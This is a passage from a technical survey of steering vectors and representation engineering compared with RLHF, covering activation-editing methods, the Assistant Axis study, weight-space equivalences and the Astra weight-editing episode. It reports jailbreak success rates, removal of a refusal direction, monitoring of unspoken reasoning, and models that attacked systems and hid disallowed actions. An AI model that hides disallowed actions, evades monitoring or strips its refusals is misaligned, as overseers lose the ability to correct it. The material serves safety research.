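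*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded that steering vectors were not yet a dependable way to align models at run time. It also pointed out that developers, awkwardly, need them to produce behaviours the model does not normally show.

Steering could become less effective as models become more capable. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people usually notice and don't act on, and strong steering to a delusion. If a model could recognise an added vector as foreign, a weak push might do nothing and a strong one might damage its thinking in general. This is an intuition from human psychology, and it would need support from experiments on increasingly capable models.

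The generalisation argument also tends to understate how well reward-based training generalises. RLHF also changes the internal causes of a model's behaviour, and chat models apply their training to vast numbers of prompts that no rater ever saw. The argument therefore favours representations only if methods that target them generalise better than RLHF does.

### Few examples, small edits

Steering is attractive in practice because it needs little data or computation. Wehner and colleagues, who surveyed more than 130 papers, report that it can work with few training examples and that some methods need no labels. It adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model, and a developer can adjust it for each request. For example, a company could apply different vectors for different users without storing a separate model for each.

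Some vectors don't even need an extraction step. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed value vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used these value vectors for steering, choosing neurons based on the text that activates each one and what it contributes to the output. The neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so doing without labels reduced performance in monitoring but not in steering.

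The second part of the economy argument is that a small edit should leave the rest of the model alone. Wehner and colleagues report that representation engineering tends not to degrade a model's abilities much, but they also say that it must preserve general capabilities better before it is ready for practical use. These claims are compatible if the damage varies widely between methods and settings. But they mean that one cannot infer a small side effect from a small number of parameters. Even a single vector affects every later layer at every token where it is added.

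### Knowing what changed

RLHF slightly alters billions of weights, and the developer knows which answers the training rewarded but has no description of what the altered weights now do. A developer who adds an honesty vector instead seems to know exactly what changed.

A representation edit is a known list of numbers at a known layer, so anyone who can run the model can remove it and see what difference it makes. This helps when something goes wrong. But a label such as "honesty" comes from the researcher, who built the vector from examples that were meant to differ in honesty and may also have differed in other ways.

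In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. If a vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should appear prominently when a sparse autoencoder breaks the vector down. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a 2-billion-parameter model, the right feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance.

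The autoencoder could account for part of this striking failure. If it divides a concept among several features, or labels its features badly, even a perfect vector would fail the test. Still, the result shows that two popular methods of finding a concept inside a model can give almost completely different locations for it. Until researchers know which method to trust, a vector's name is a hypothesis about what the vector represents.

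Inspecting a model's internals can still make other methods more legible. Shone and Dunlap examined public models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the removal methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and examining the neurons helped show how. Such a model could have passed tests based only on its answers. Legibility is therefore a stronger reason to check a model's representations than to trust an edit to them.

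### Reasoning that leaves no text

Developers currently learn a lot about a model by reading its written reasoning, but this will help less if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, activations will contain a growing share of the evidence about why a model acted as it did.

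The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of the mechanisms inside a model, but it now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of this research monitors for misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words. Some investigates past incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led to the decision.

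Other developers use internals in similar ways. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring its own agents. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and further automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives an example in which researchers change activations rather than just read them, steering a model so that it does not think it is being tested. This can make safety tests more informative, because a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well.

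However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judges in an issue brief that interpretability methods could one day match or exceed the monitoring of written reasoning but do not yet. It adds that models with standard architectures still have to write out their steps when a problem needs a long sequence of them. It therefore recommends keeping such architectures, other things being equal, until interpretability catches up.

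Except for steering during tests, these uses involve reading representations, and they supplement training on outputs. The decline of written reasoning is a strong reason to build better probes, but it isn't a direct reason for developers to correct a model by editing its activations.

### Encoding, cause and separation

Editing a representation works as intended only if the model encodes the concept in a form that researchers can find, the encoding causes the behaviour, and researchers can change it without changing other concepts. Monitoring requires only that a probe can detect the encoding and that the encoding stays reliable.

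Most methods look for the encoding with the help of the linear representation hypothesis, which in its usual form treats an activation $\mathbf{h}$ as approximately a sum

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is its intensity. Two predictions follow. Moving further along one direction should give more of the same concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

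Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, produced counterexamples to both. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector $\mathbf{v}$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\mathbf{v}$ at each strength steers a model towards a different task and none of the other three. One of the tasks is to write responses with a negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

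One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since Hewitt optimised them to have strange properties, and that vectors obtained by averaging real activations would behave better. Hewitt replies that an average in thousands of dimensions is strange too, and that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better while preserving text quality. The claim that some vectors are more natural needs a precise definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist.

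The experiments prove that models can process a direction in a highly nonlinear way, but not that they usually do. Nobody has shown that doubling an ordinary honesty vector makes a model do something unrelated to honesty. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, but objects to relying on linearity in safety work. Developers should therefore test a vector at every strength and in every combination they plan to use, instead of extrapolating from one successful setting.

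Researchers can't confirm that a vector is the model's representation of a concept just by checking that steering with it changes the output as expected. Hewitt's vector would pass this check for four different concepts, and many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small change, adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations shifts the gap in log-probability between two answers by about $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the gap. Any vector at right angles to $\mathbf{g}$ can be added to $\mathbf{v}$ without changing this shift, and with 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent ones. As in RLHF, the outputs don't fully determine the internals, though tests on more varied prompts narrow the choice.

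There is better evidence that encodings can cause behaviour. Lee and colleagues made GPT-2 medium produce toxic text again by rescaling the key vectors of seven neurons, and Shone and Dunlap changed models' behaviour by steering with neurons chosen for their apparent meaning. These effects are hard to explain if the encodings merely accompanied the behaviour. But toxicity is largely a matter of word choice, and a causal role there doesn't establish one for a more abstract concept such as honesty.

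Whether a model's honesty can be changed without affecting its politeness depends partly on the angle between the directions that represent them. Suppose the direction that later layers read as politeness has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the honesty direction. Pushing the activations 10 units along honesty then also pushes them 3 units along politeness. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would hardly interfere, since their cosine similarity typically has a magnitude between 0.01 and 0.02. But training does not place concepts at random, and concepts that often occur together may well share part of their encoding. Even orthogonal directions can interfere, because later layers are nonlinear and can respond to a combination of vectors in ways that can't be predicted from either vector alone.

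### Does easier control mean easier misuse?

Even if all of this works, better control may not make the world safer. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that exceeds people in virtually every cognitive ability. An AGI with the wrong goals might take power from humanity. But an AGI that reliably does what its operators want would give them enormous power, which some might use to dominate everyone else. They argue that this misuse would be very hard without alignment techniques, because nobody could get the system to carry out a plan.

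They apply the argument to both approaches. In their account, representation engineering inserts internal representations that can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same technique can make it more dishonest. RLHF and similar methods train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to give dangerous information to someone who asks for it. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users regularly get around it with jailbreaks, and a small amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite it.

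Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the risk from a technique depends largely on who can use it. Anyone who can talk to a model can try a jailbreak. Applying RLHF requires at least a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Representation engineering requires access to the activations, which only the developer has, unless the weights are public or someone steals them. The developer's staff can use both RLHF and representation engineering, and so can a government that coerces the staff.

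On this account, misuse is not a reason to prefer training on outputs. While a developer keeps the weights private, representation engineering is harder for outsiders to abuse than output training. Once the weights are public, that protection disappears, and the ease of steering becomes a disadvantage, because a malicious user can also find a steering direction from a few examples.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and don't think the trade-off is inevitable. For instance, a system aligned with everyone's interests would not serve a few people at the expense of the rest. They also favour work on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under attack without making the model easier to redirect, and they particularly emphasise governance.

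Their objection applies to changing representations more than to reading them. A probe used to detect attempts to build a weapon gives a user no extra control over the model. The direction the probe uses is still sensitive, because someone with access to the activations could try to steer the model with it.

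## How are representations changed while a model runs?

Steering methods differ in how they choose the change to a model's activations and whether that change depends on the text the model is processing. Some methods can be reproduced exactly by editing the model's weights.

### Making a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to write more formally. The usual procedure has six steps:

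1. Write contrasting prompts. The developer takes a few hundred questions and has the model answer each one formally and then casually. The two sets should differ in formality and in as little else as possible. If the formal answers also happen to be longer, the vector will partly stand for length.
2. Record activations. Software saves the residual stream while the model processes both sets. Panickssery and colleagues saved it only at the answer letter. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged it over all the tokens of a written answer.
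3. Subtract the means. The formal average minus the casual average gives one candidate vector for each layer.
4. Choose a layer and a strength. No formula gives either, so the developer tries several combinations on spare prompts. An early layer may not have formed the concept yet, and after a late one there is little computation left for the vector to influence. Lu and colleagues set the strength relative to the average length of the activations at that layer, which makes settings easier to compare between models.
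5. Apply the vector. Software adds it at the chosen layer, either at every token or only at the tokens the model writes.
6. Evaluate the result. The developer checks new prompts for formality and for damage to other abilities, and repeats the test with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector works equally well, the direction isn't what caused the effect. Every strength needs its own test, since Hewitt found a vector that steers towards different tasks at different strengths.

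### Four formulas and one activation

The main methods are easiest to compare in two dimensions. Suppose the formal answers have an average activation of (3, 1) and the casual ones (1, 1). The difference is the steering vector $\mathbf{v} = (2, 0)$, and scaling it to length one gives the direction $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0)$. Suppose also that the model is partway through a rather casual reply, with activation $\mathbf{h} = (0.5, 2)$.

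Contrastive activation addition adds the vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the activation becomes (2.5, 2).

Inference-time intervention uses probes to decide where to steer. Li, Patel and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper of the same name, with the aim of making models more truthful. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens separately. The method fits a probe to the output of every head, keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate, and shifts only those:

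$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\sigma\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the output of one head, $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction for that head, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along $\mathbf{u}$. Because the shift is multiplied by $\sigma$, heads whose activations vary more along $\mathbf{u}$ are shifted further. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 3, the example activation moves by 1.5 to (2, 2).

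Projection removes the concept's direction from the activation:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

The result is (0, 2). Researchers have stopped models refusing requests by removing the component along the refusal direction in this way. However, zero isn't necessarily neutral. In this example, the casual answers average 1 along the direction and the formal answers average 3, so projection moves the activation further from the formal average than a typical casual answer is. A developer who wants a neutral value could set the component to 2, the midpoint, instead of removing it.

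Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, sets a floor $\tau$ for the component along $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{u}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u} - \tau,\; 0)$$

With a floor of 1, the component is 0.5 too low, so the formula adds 0.5 and gives (1, 2). If the component is already above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. (Replacing the minimum with a maximum turns the floor into a ceiling.)

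The methods differ more visibly on an activation that is already very formal, such as (3.5, 2):

| Method | (0.5, 2) becomes | (3.5, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive addition, $\alpha = 1$ | (2.5, 2) | (5.5, 2) |
| Inference-time intervention, $\alpha = 3$, $\sigma = 0.5$ | (2, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Projection | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Capping, floor of 1 | (1, 2) | (3.5, 2) |

Both kinds of addition push the formal activation well past the formal average of 3, to values the model may rarely produce on its own, while capping leaves that activation unchanged.

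All four methods move activations along a straight line that the developer fixes in advance. In flow-based steering, the developer instead trains a small network that takes an activation and returns a direction and speed. Software then moves the activation in a series of short steps, running the network again at each one. The network is trained to move the casual activations, as a group, to where the formal ones are. The path can bend, and different activations can go to different places, which helps if formality looks different in a legal letter and a recipe. However, the developer has to train another network and can no longer describe the edit as a single known vector.

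### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues developed capping to stop chat models from slipping out of character. Post-training teaches a model to play a helpful Assistant, but the model can still play the many other characters it learned in pretraining. In a January 2026 study, they examined where the Assistant sits among these characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

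The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation, and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They used another model to judge whether each answer was in character, then averaged the activations over the answers that passed to get the vector for that role.

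The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between each pair of models. Ghosts and bards were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other, with the default Assistant close to them. To define the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues went back to subtracting means, taking the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. They recommend this version because the first component in another model might measure something else.

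The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Adding it to base models, which had only been through pretraining, made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and the like when they completed the phrase "My job is to". Later training apparently built the Assistant partly out of helpful human characters already present in the base model.

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay near the Assistant end by having other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing help. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and its self-awareness, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak. All three models did this with all three simulated users.

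The researchers call this movement "drift", which may be misleading because the model's position mostly reflects what the user has just said. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. A string of emotional messages therefore keeps the model away from the Assistant end, and a practical question can bring it back. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker of inside information and was giving unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the Assistant's range, and it then refused half the time when the user asked about getting a fake passport.

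Models also tend to give more harmful answers when they are farther from the Assistant. The researchers put models into 2,750 different starting positions by assigning roles, then asked 440 harmful questions from each. Position had a moderate correlation with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and models at the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

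Lu and colleagues tested capping mainly on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona likely to cooperate. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, whereas the same questions asked without a jailbreak got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Capping one layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped several adjacent layers in the later half of the network (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama). The best setting cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall overall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings raised some scores slightly.

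This is a good result for an edit that doesn't change the weights, but a 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The researchers also chose the setting that did best on these tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works.

At the setting the researchers chose, capping will often adjust ordinary Assistant answers, although Anthropic's summary of the study presents it as a light touch that only acts when activations leave their normal range. They put the floor at the 25th percentile of all the recorded positions, which they say is also roughly the average position of ordinary Assistant answers, so many of those answers must fall below it. The stable test scores suggest that this does little harm, at least to the abilities those tests cover.

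Lu and colleagues also replayed individual conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged about its own consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had presented itself as having a special relationship with a distressed user, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped version treated the same message as a sign of serious distress. The replays reused the user's original messages, so they don't show how a real person would have responded to the better answers.

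Capping complements training on outputs, because the floor is useful only if earlier training has produced an Assistant worth staying close to. Lu and colleagues conclude that this training moves a model into the right region but only "loosely tethers" it there, and they suggest steering during training as another possible remedy. They didn't test whether further RLHF on emotional and philosophical conversations would have worked as well as capping. None of their three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

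### Learning the vector from preferences

Cao and colleagues trained their steering vector on outputs instead of subtracting means, with a method called bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). Write $\pi_{\mathbf{v}}(y|x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ when software adds $\mathbf{v}$ at the chosen layer, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability without it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{v}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{d\mathbf{v}}(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)} - d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{d\mathbf{v}}(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

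averaged over the preference data, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. When $d$ is $+1$, this is the DPO loss with the unsteered model as the reference, except that the only thing training can adjust is $\mathbf{v}$. When $d$ is $-1$, the software subtracts the vector, and the loss rewards making the rejected answer more likely. The same vector therefore learns to work in both directions, and a user can turn the behaviour up or down by changing the multiplier.

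*YaPO* (2026) also trains a vector on preferences, but inside a sparse autoencoder. The software adds a learned adjustment to a small number of the autoencoder's features and converts the result back into an activation. This is meant to keep concepts separate, because an ordinary vector tends to mix several of them, which is a problem when the wanted behaviours are closely related, such as the values of neighbouring cultures. A sparse vector also gives researchers a short list of features to inspect, though they still have to trust that the features' labels are accurate.

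Xu and colleagues compared difference-in-means vectors with trained ones at the same layer of the same models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In a multiple-choice test of psychopathic traits, the unsteered models chose the target answer 50% of the time. Difference-in-means vectors raised this only to 53% and 55%, while vectors trained with a preference loss called RePS raised it to 98% and 88%. The gap was smaller when the models wrote freely about seeking power and a judge model scored the text from 0 to 4. The difference-in-means vector raised Gemma's score from 1.87 to 2.95, and the RePS vector raised it to 3.61. In both models, the difference-in-means vector achieved roughly two thirds of the RePS vector's gain.

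Xu and colleagues also designed a loss of their own, SPLIT, which has two parts. One part trains the model to predict both the wanted and the unwanted answer, so that it keeps writing sensible text of either kind. The other applies only while the wanted answer's advantage in log-probability is below a set margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \gamma\,\max\big(0,\; \theta - (\mathcal{L}_n - \mathcal{L}_p)\big)$$

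$\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_n$ are the losses on the wanted and unwanted answers, $\theta$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is a weight. Once the gap between the two losses reaches the margin, there is no reward for widening it further. SPLIT vectors scored 99% and 98% on the psychopathy test, and slightly beat RePS vectors on power-seeking.

These interventions all had the same form, so the difference in results must come from their targets, and here the target based on output text worked better. But vectors trained on that target share the weaknesses of other output-based training, such as learning to flatter raters who like flattery.

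### Which edits fit into the weights

Some steering edits can become permanent weight edits with no approximation. Suppose a matrix $W$ reads $\mathbf{x}$ and writes $W\mathbf{x}$ to the residual stream. Projecting out the direction $\mathbf{u}$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{u}^\top W\mathbf{x}) = (I - \mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top)\,W\mathbf{x}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A developer can calculate $(I - \mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top)W$ once, save it in place of $W$, and get the same outputs without any steering software. To keep the direction out of the whole stream, the developer has to do this to every matrix that writes to it, including the table that supplies each token's first list of numbers.

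A constant offset $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ cannot be added by changing a layer's weight matrix $W$. Any matrix maps zero to zero, so no replacement $W'$ can satisfy $W'\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$ for every $\mathbf{x}$. If the layer has a bias term $\mathbf{b}$, the developer can add the offset exactly by changing $\mathbf{b}$ to $\mathbf{b} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$, but many current models, including the Llama family, mostly lack bias terms.

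A change to $W$ can still act much like a bias, because the activations in a real network don't take every possible value. Suppose one of the numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ is almost always close to 5. Adding $\mathbf{v}/5$ to the matching column of $W$ then almost always adds about $\mathbf{v}$ to the output. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that training can produce this kind of change on its own. Syed studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often gets stuck repeating itself when it reasons. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model finished reasoning on only one or two of 500 competition mathematics problems, and its accuracy was 15.4%.

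Syed fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on correct answers that the model had written itself. After a few minutes of training on one graphics processor, accuracy rose to between 39.0% and 45.5%, compared with 16.3% when the trained weights were in random positions. The largest gradients were on weights that multiply the most nearly constant activation in each of the first three layers. Changing those weights is therefore much like adding a bias term, which the model lacks. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model gave the same accuracy as editing only those weights, so the fine-tuning was in effect a steering vector.

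Capping fits neither a matrix nor a bias, because it acts on some activations and not on others. It is equivalent to something else that transformers contain, though. The formula for capping can also be written as

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \max(0,\; \tau - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

This is the formula for a single feed-forward neuron with key vector $-\mathbf{u}$, value vector $\mathbf{u}$ and a threshold. The neuron outputs zero when the activation is far enough along $\mathbf{u}$, and otherwise moves it further in that direction. Adding this neuron to an existing model would usually require a new component, since most current models use a smoother activation function and rescale the residual stream before it reaches their neurons.

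### One equation for steering and fine-tuning

Two papers from 2026 try to treat steering and fine-tuning as versions of one operation. Xu and colleagues start from a single layer that computes $W\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{b}$, and write every method as

$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = (W + m_1\Delta W)\,\mathbf{h}_i + (\mathbf{b} + m_2\Delta\mathbf{b})$$

A steering vector changes only the bias term, while full fine-tuning of the layer changes both the weight matrix and the bias. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, changes only the matrix and requires the change, $\Delta W$, to be the product of two thin matrices. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a LoRA edit of rank 8 has about 65,500 parameters, 16 times as many as a steering vector but far fewer than the full matrix.

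The multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ mean that a developer can turn a fine-tuned edit up or down, just like a steering vector. Xu and colleagues' tests at increasing strengths gave much the same curve for all three kinds of edit. Before levelling off, the log-odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one rose in a straight line. They explain this with the equation

$$\text{preference log-odds} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$$

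where $\alpha$ measures how well the edit lines up with the direction for the concept, and $D(m)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the edit gets larger. Their hypothesis is that pretraining confines activations to a familiar region, and that the later layers become less reliable when an edit pushes activations out of it. $D(m)$ stands for this loss of reliability.

In most cases, the equation accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the measurements. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the curve has nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth shapes, and because Xu and colleagues assumed the familiar region instead of measuring it. The curves are similar across methods whether or not the hypothesis is correct, which suggests that a developer gains more from choosing a sensible strength than from choosing between a vector and a matrix.

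*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* asks a more specific question: when could a shift in the activations reproduce what fine-tuning does? It considers the type of feed-forward part found in most current models,

$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{h}) = W_d\,\mathbf{m}, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \phi(W_g\mathbf{h}) \odot W_u\mathbf{h}$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Suppose fine-tuning makes small changes to all three matrices. The changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$ affect the output by way of $\Delta W_g\mathbf{h}$ and $\Delta W_u\mathbf{h}$. Shifting the input by $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ has an effect of just the same form, with $W_g\Delta\mathbf{h}$ and $W_u\Delta\mathbf{h}$ in their place. But fine-tuning also produces a term $\Delta W_d\,\mathbf{m}$, and an input shift has no counterpart to it. Steering after the feed-forward part can supply the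 missing term.

The paper recommends steering one step later, at the end of the whole layer, after the feed-forward output has been added to the residual stream. In a Llama model, the feed-forward output made up only 40% to 70% of the total size at that point, so steering it alone would miss changes from attention or earlier layers.

"Steering" has a broader meaning in this paper than adding a vector. The researchers put a small trainable network at the end of every layer, which reads the activation and calculates a shift to suit it:

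$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + W_2\,\phi(W_1\mathbf{h})$$

These networks were trained on question answering, mathematics and other reasoning tasks, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, even though the method trains at most 0.04% as many parameters. Training one constant vector per layer instead left an average shortfall of 1.7 to 4.7 points. Letting the change depend on the input therefore improves accuracy, but constant vectors still do surprisingly well.

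The same small networks also worked with reward-based training. The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 10.2% to 81.5% when training adjusted LoRA weights, and to 84.7% when training adjusted the steering networks. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a model's original weights unchanged and train whatever part of the system a developer makes adjustable, including the run-time shifts.

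The equivalence holds only for small changes, and the paper gives a simple case in which it fails. Suppose a layer adds its input $x$ to a feature $F(x) = \max(0, x)$, so an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of −1 gives −1. Fine-tuning the weight on $F$ can change the first output but not the second, because $F(-1)$ is zero. Steering that rescales the layer's output can change both, but the first will always be −2 times the second. Neither method alone can produce outputs of 3 and −2, but the two together can, by halving the weight on $F$ and doubling the layer's output.

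This is a reason to train both at once, but the obvious way of doing so helped little because the two parts learned nearly the same thing. Forcing them to change the representations in perpendicular directions helped, though the gains over the better single method were mostly small, and some tasks showed none.

Researchers can also apply the contrast used to build steering vectors to weight changes instead of activations. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracted one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the difference to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. In tests on sycophancy and other behaviours, they found that this method often generalises further than activation steering.

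### A weight edit that was steering

A widely read experiment in November 2026 showed how easily steering can be mistaken for something else. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model whose reasoning loops Syed studied, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and its score on the 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1% with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The paper presented this as evidence that AI systems can read and write network weights "natively".

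Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through what Astra had done. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version that goes round in circles. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted. The result, scaled to length one, was a direction $\mathbf{u}$ for looping. Astra then edited the value vectors of feed-forward neurons in two layers:

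$$\mathbf{v}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{v}_i - \alpha\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\,\mathbf{u}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is a projection folded into the weights. Applying it to every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while the same edit with a random direction gave 12.5%. Larger values of $\alpha$ worked better. Astra's final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on only the 64 neurons per layer that contributed most to looping, so a neuron that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away from looping five times as hard.

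At every token, the edit therefore adds

$$-\alpha\Big(\sum_i m_i\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\Big)\,\mathbf{u}$$

to the residual stream, where $m_i$ is a neuron's activation and the sum covers the edited neurons. The direction is always $\mathbf{u}$, and only the amount depends on the text. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, concluded that Astra had carried out a special case of activation steering, in which the strength of the push is a linear function of the current activations. They improved on the edit by training the part that sets the strength and keeping Astra's direction.

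Honnibal (2026) makes a related criticism in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer would. It did read raw weights in some of the other experiments, but those networks had at most 172,000 weights.

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the unedited Qwen model already scores 44% to 52% with its extended reasoning switched off, which is the default. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. The Qwen edit reduced looping but added little or no mathematical ability.

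Researchers disagree somewhat about how much Astra's ingenuity mattered. Wang and colleagues found that the texts Astra invented gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own reasoning. Barry found a smaller difference. He labelled looping passages in Qwen's own reasoning with a simple repetition detector, subtracted averages to get a direction, and used a standard optimisation method to choose which neurons to change and by how much. The resulting edit scored 47.8% on the 500 problems, against 51.7% when he used Astra's direction with the same optimisation method. Both edits changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's original edit, which scored 50.9% in his test.

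Astra's edit alters the weights, as fine-tuning does, but its direction came from a contrast between activations, as in ordinary steering. Astra chose the strength and the neurons by trying out edits and checking the model's answers. Finding the direction took 15 minutes, by Barry's estimate, and the output-guided search took about eight hours.

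## How can training be aimed at representations?

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out its steering vector, so a developer who wants a lasting change has to make that change in the weights. One way is to train with a loss computed from the model's activations. Another is to keep an ordinary loss on text but alter the activations during training, which changes what the model learns from the same data.

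### Pushing harmful activations away

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but a model tricked into starting a harmful answer can usually finish it. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to interrupt the harmful answer. They reasoned that the activations behind harmful text should be similar whichever attack led to it, so a developer would not have to anticipate every attack.

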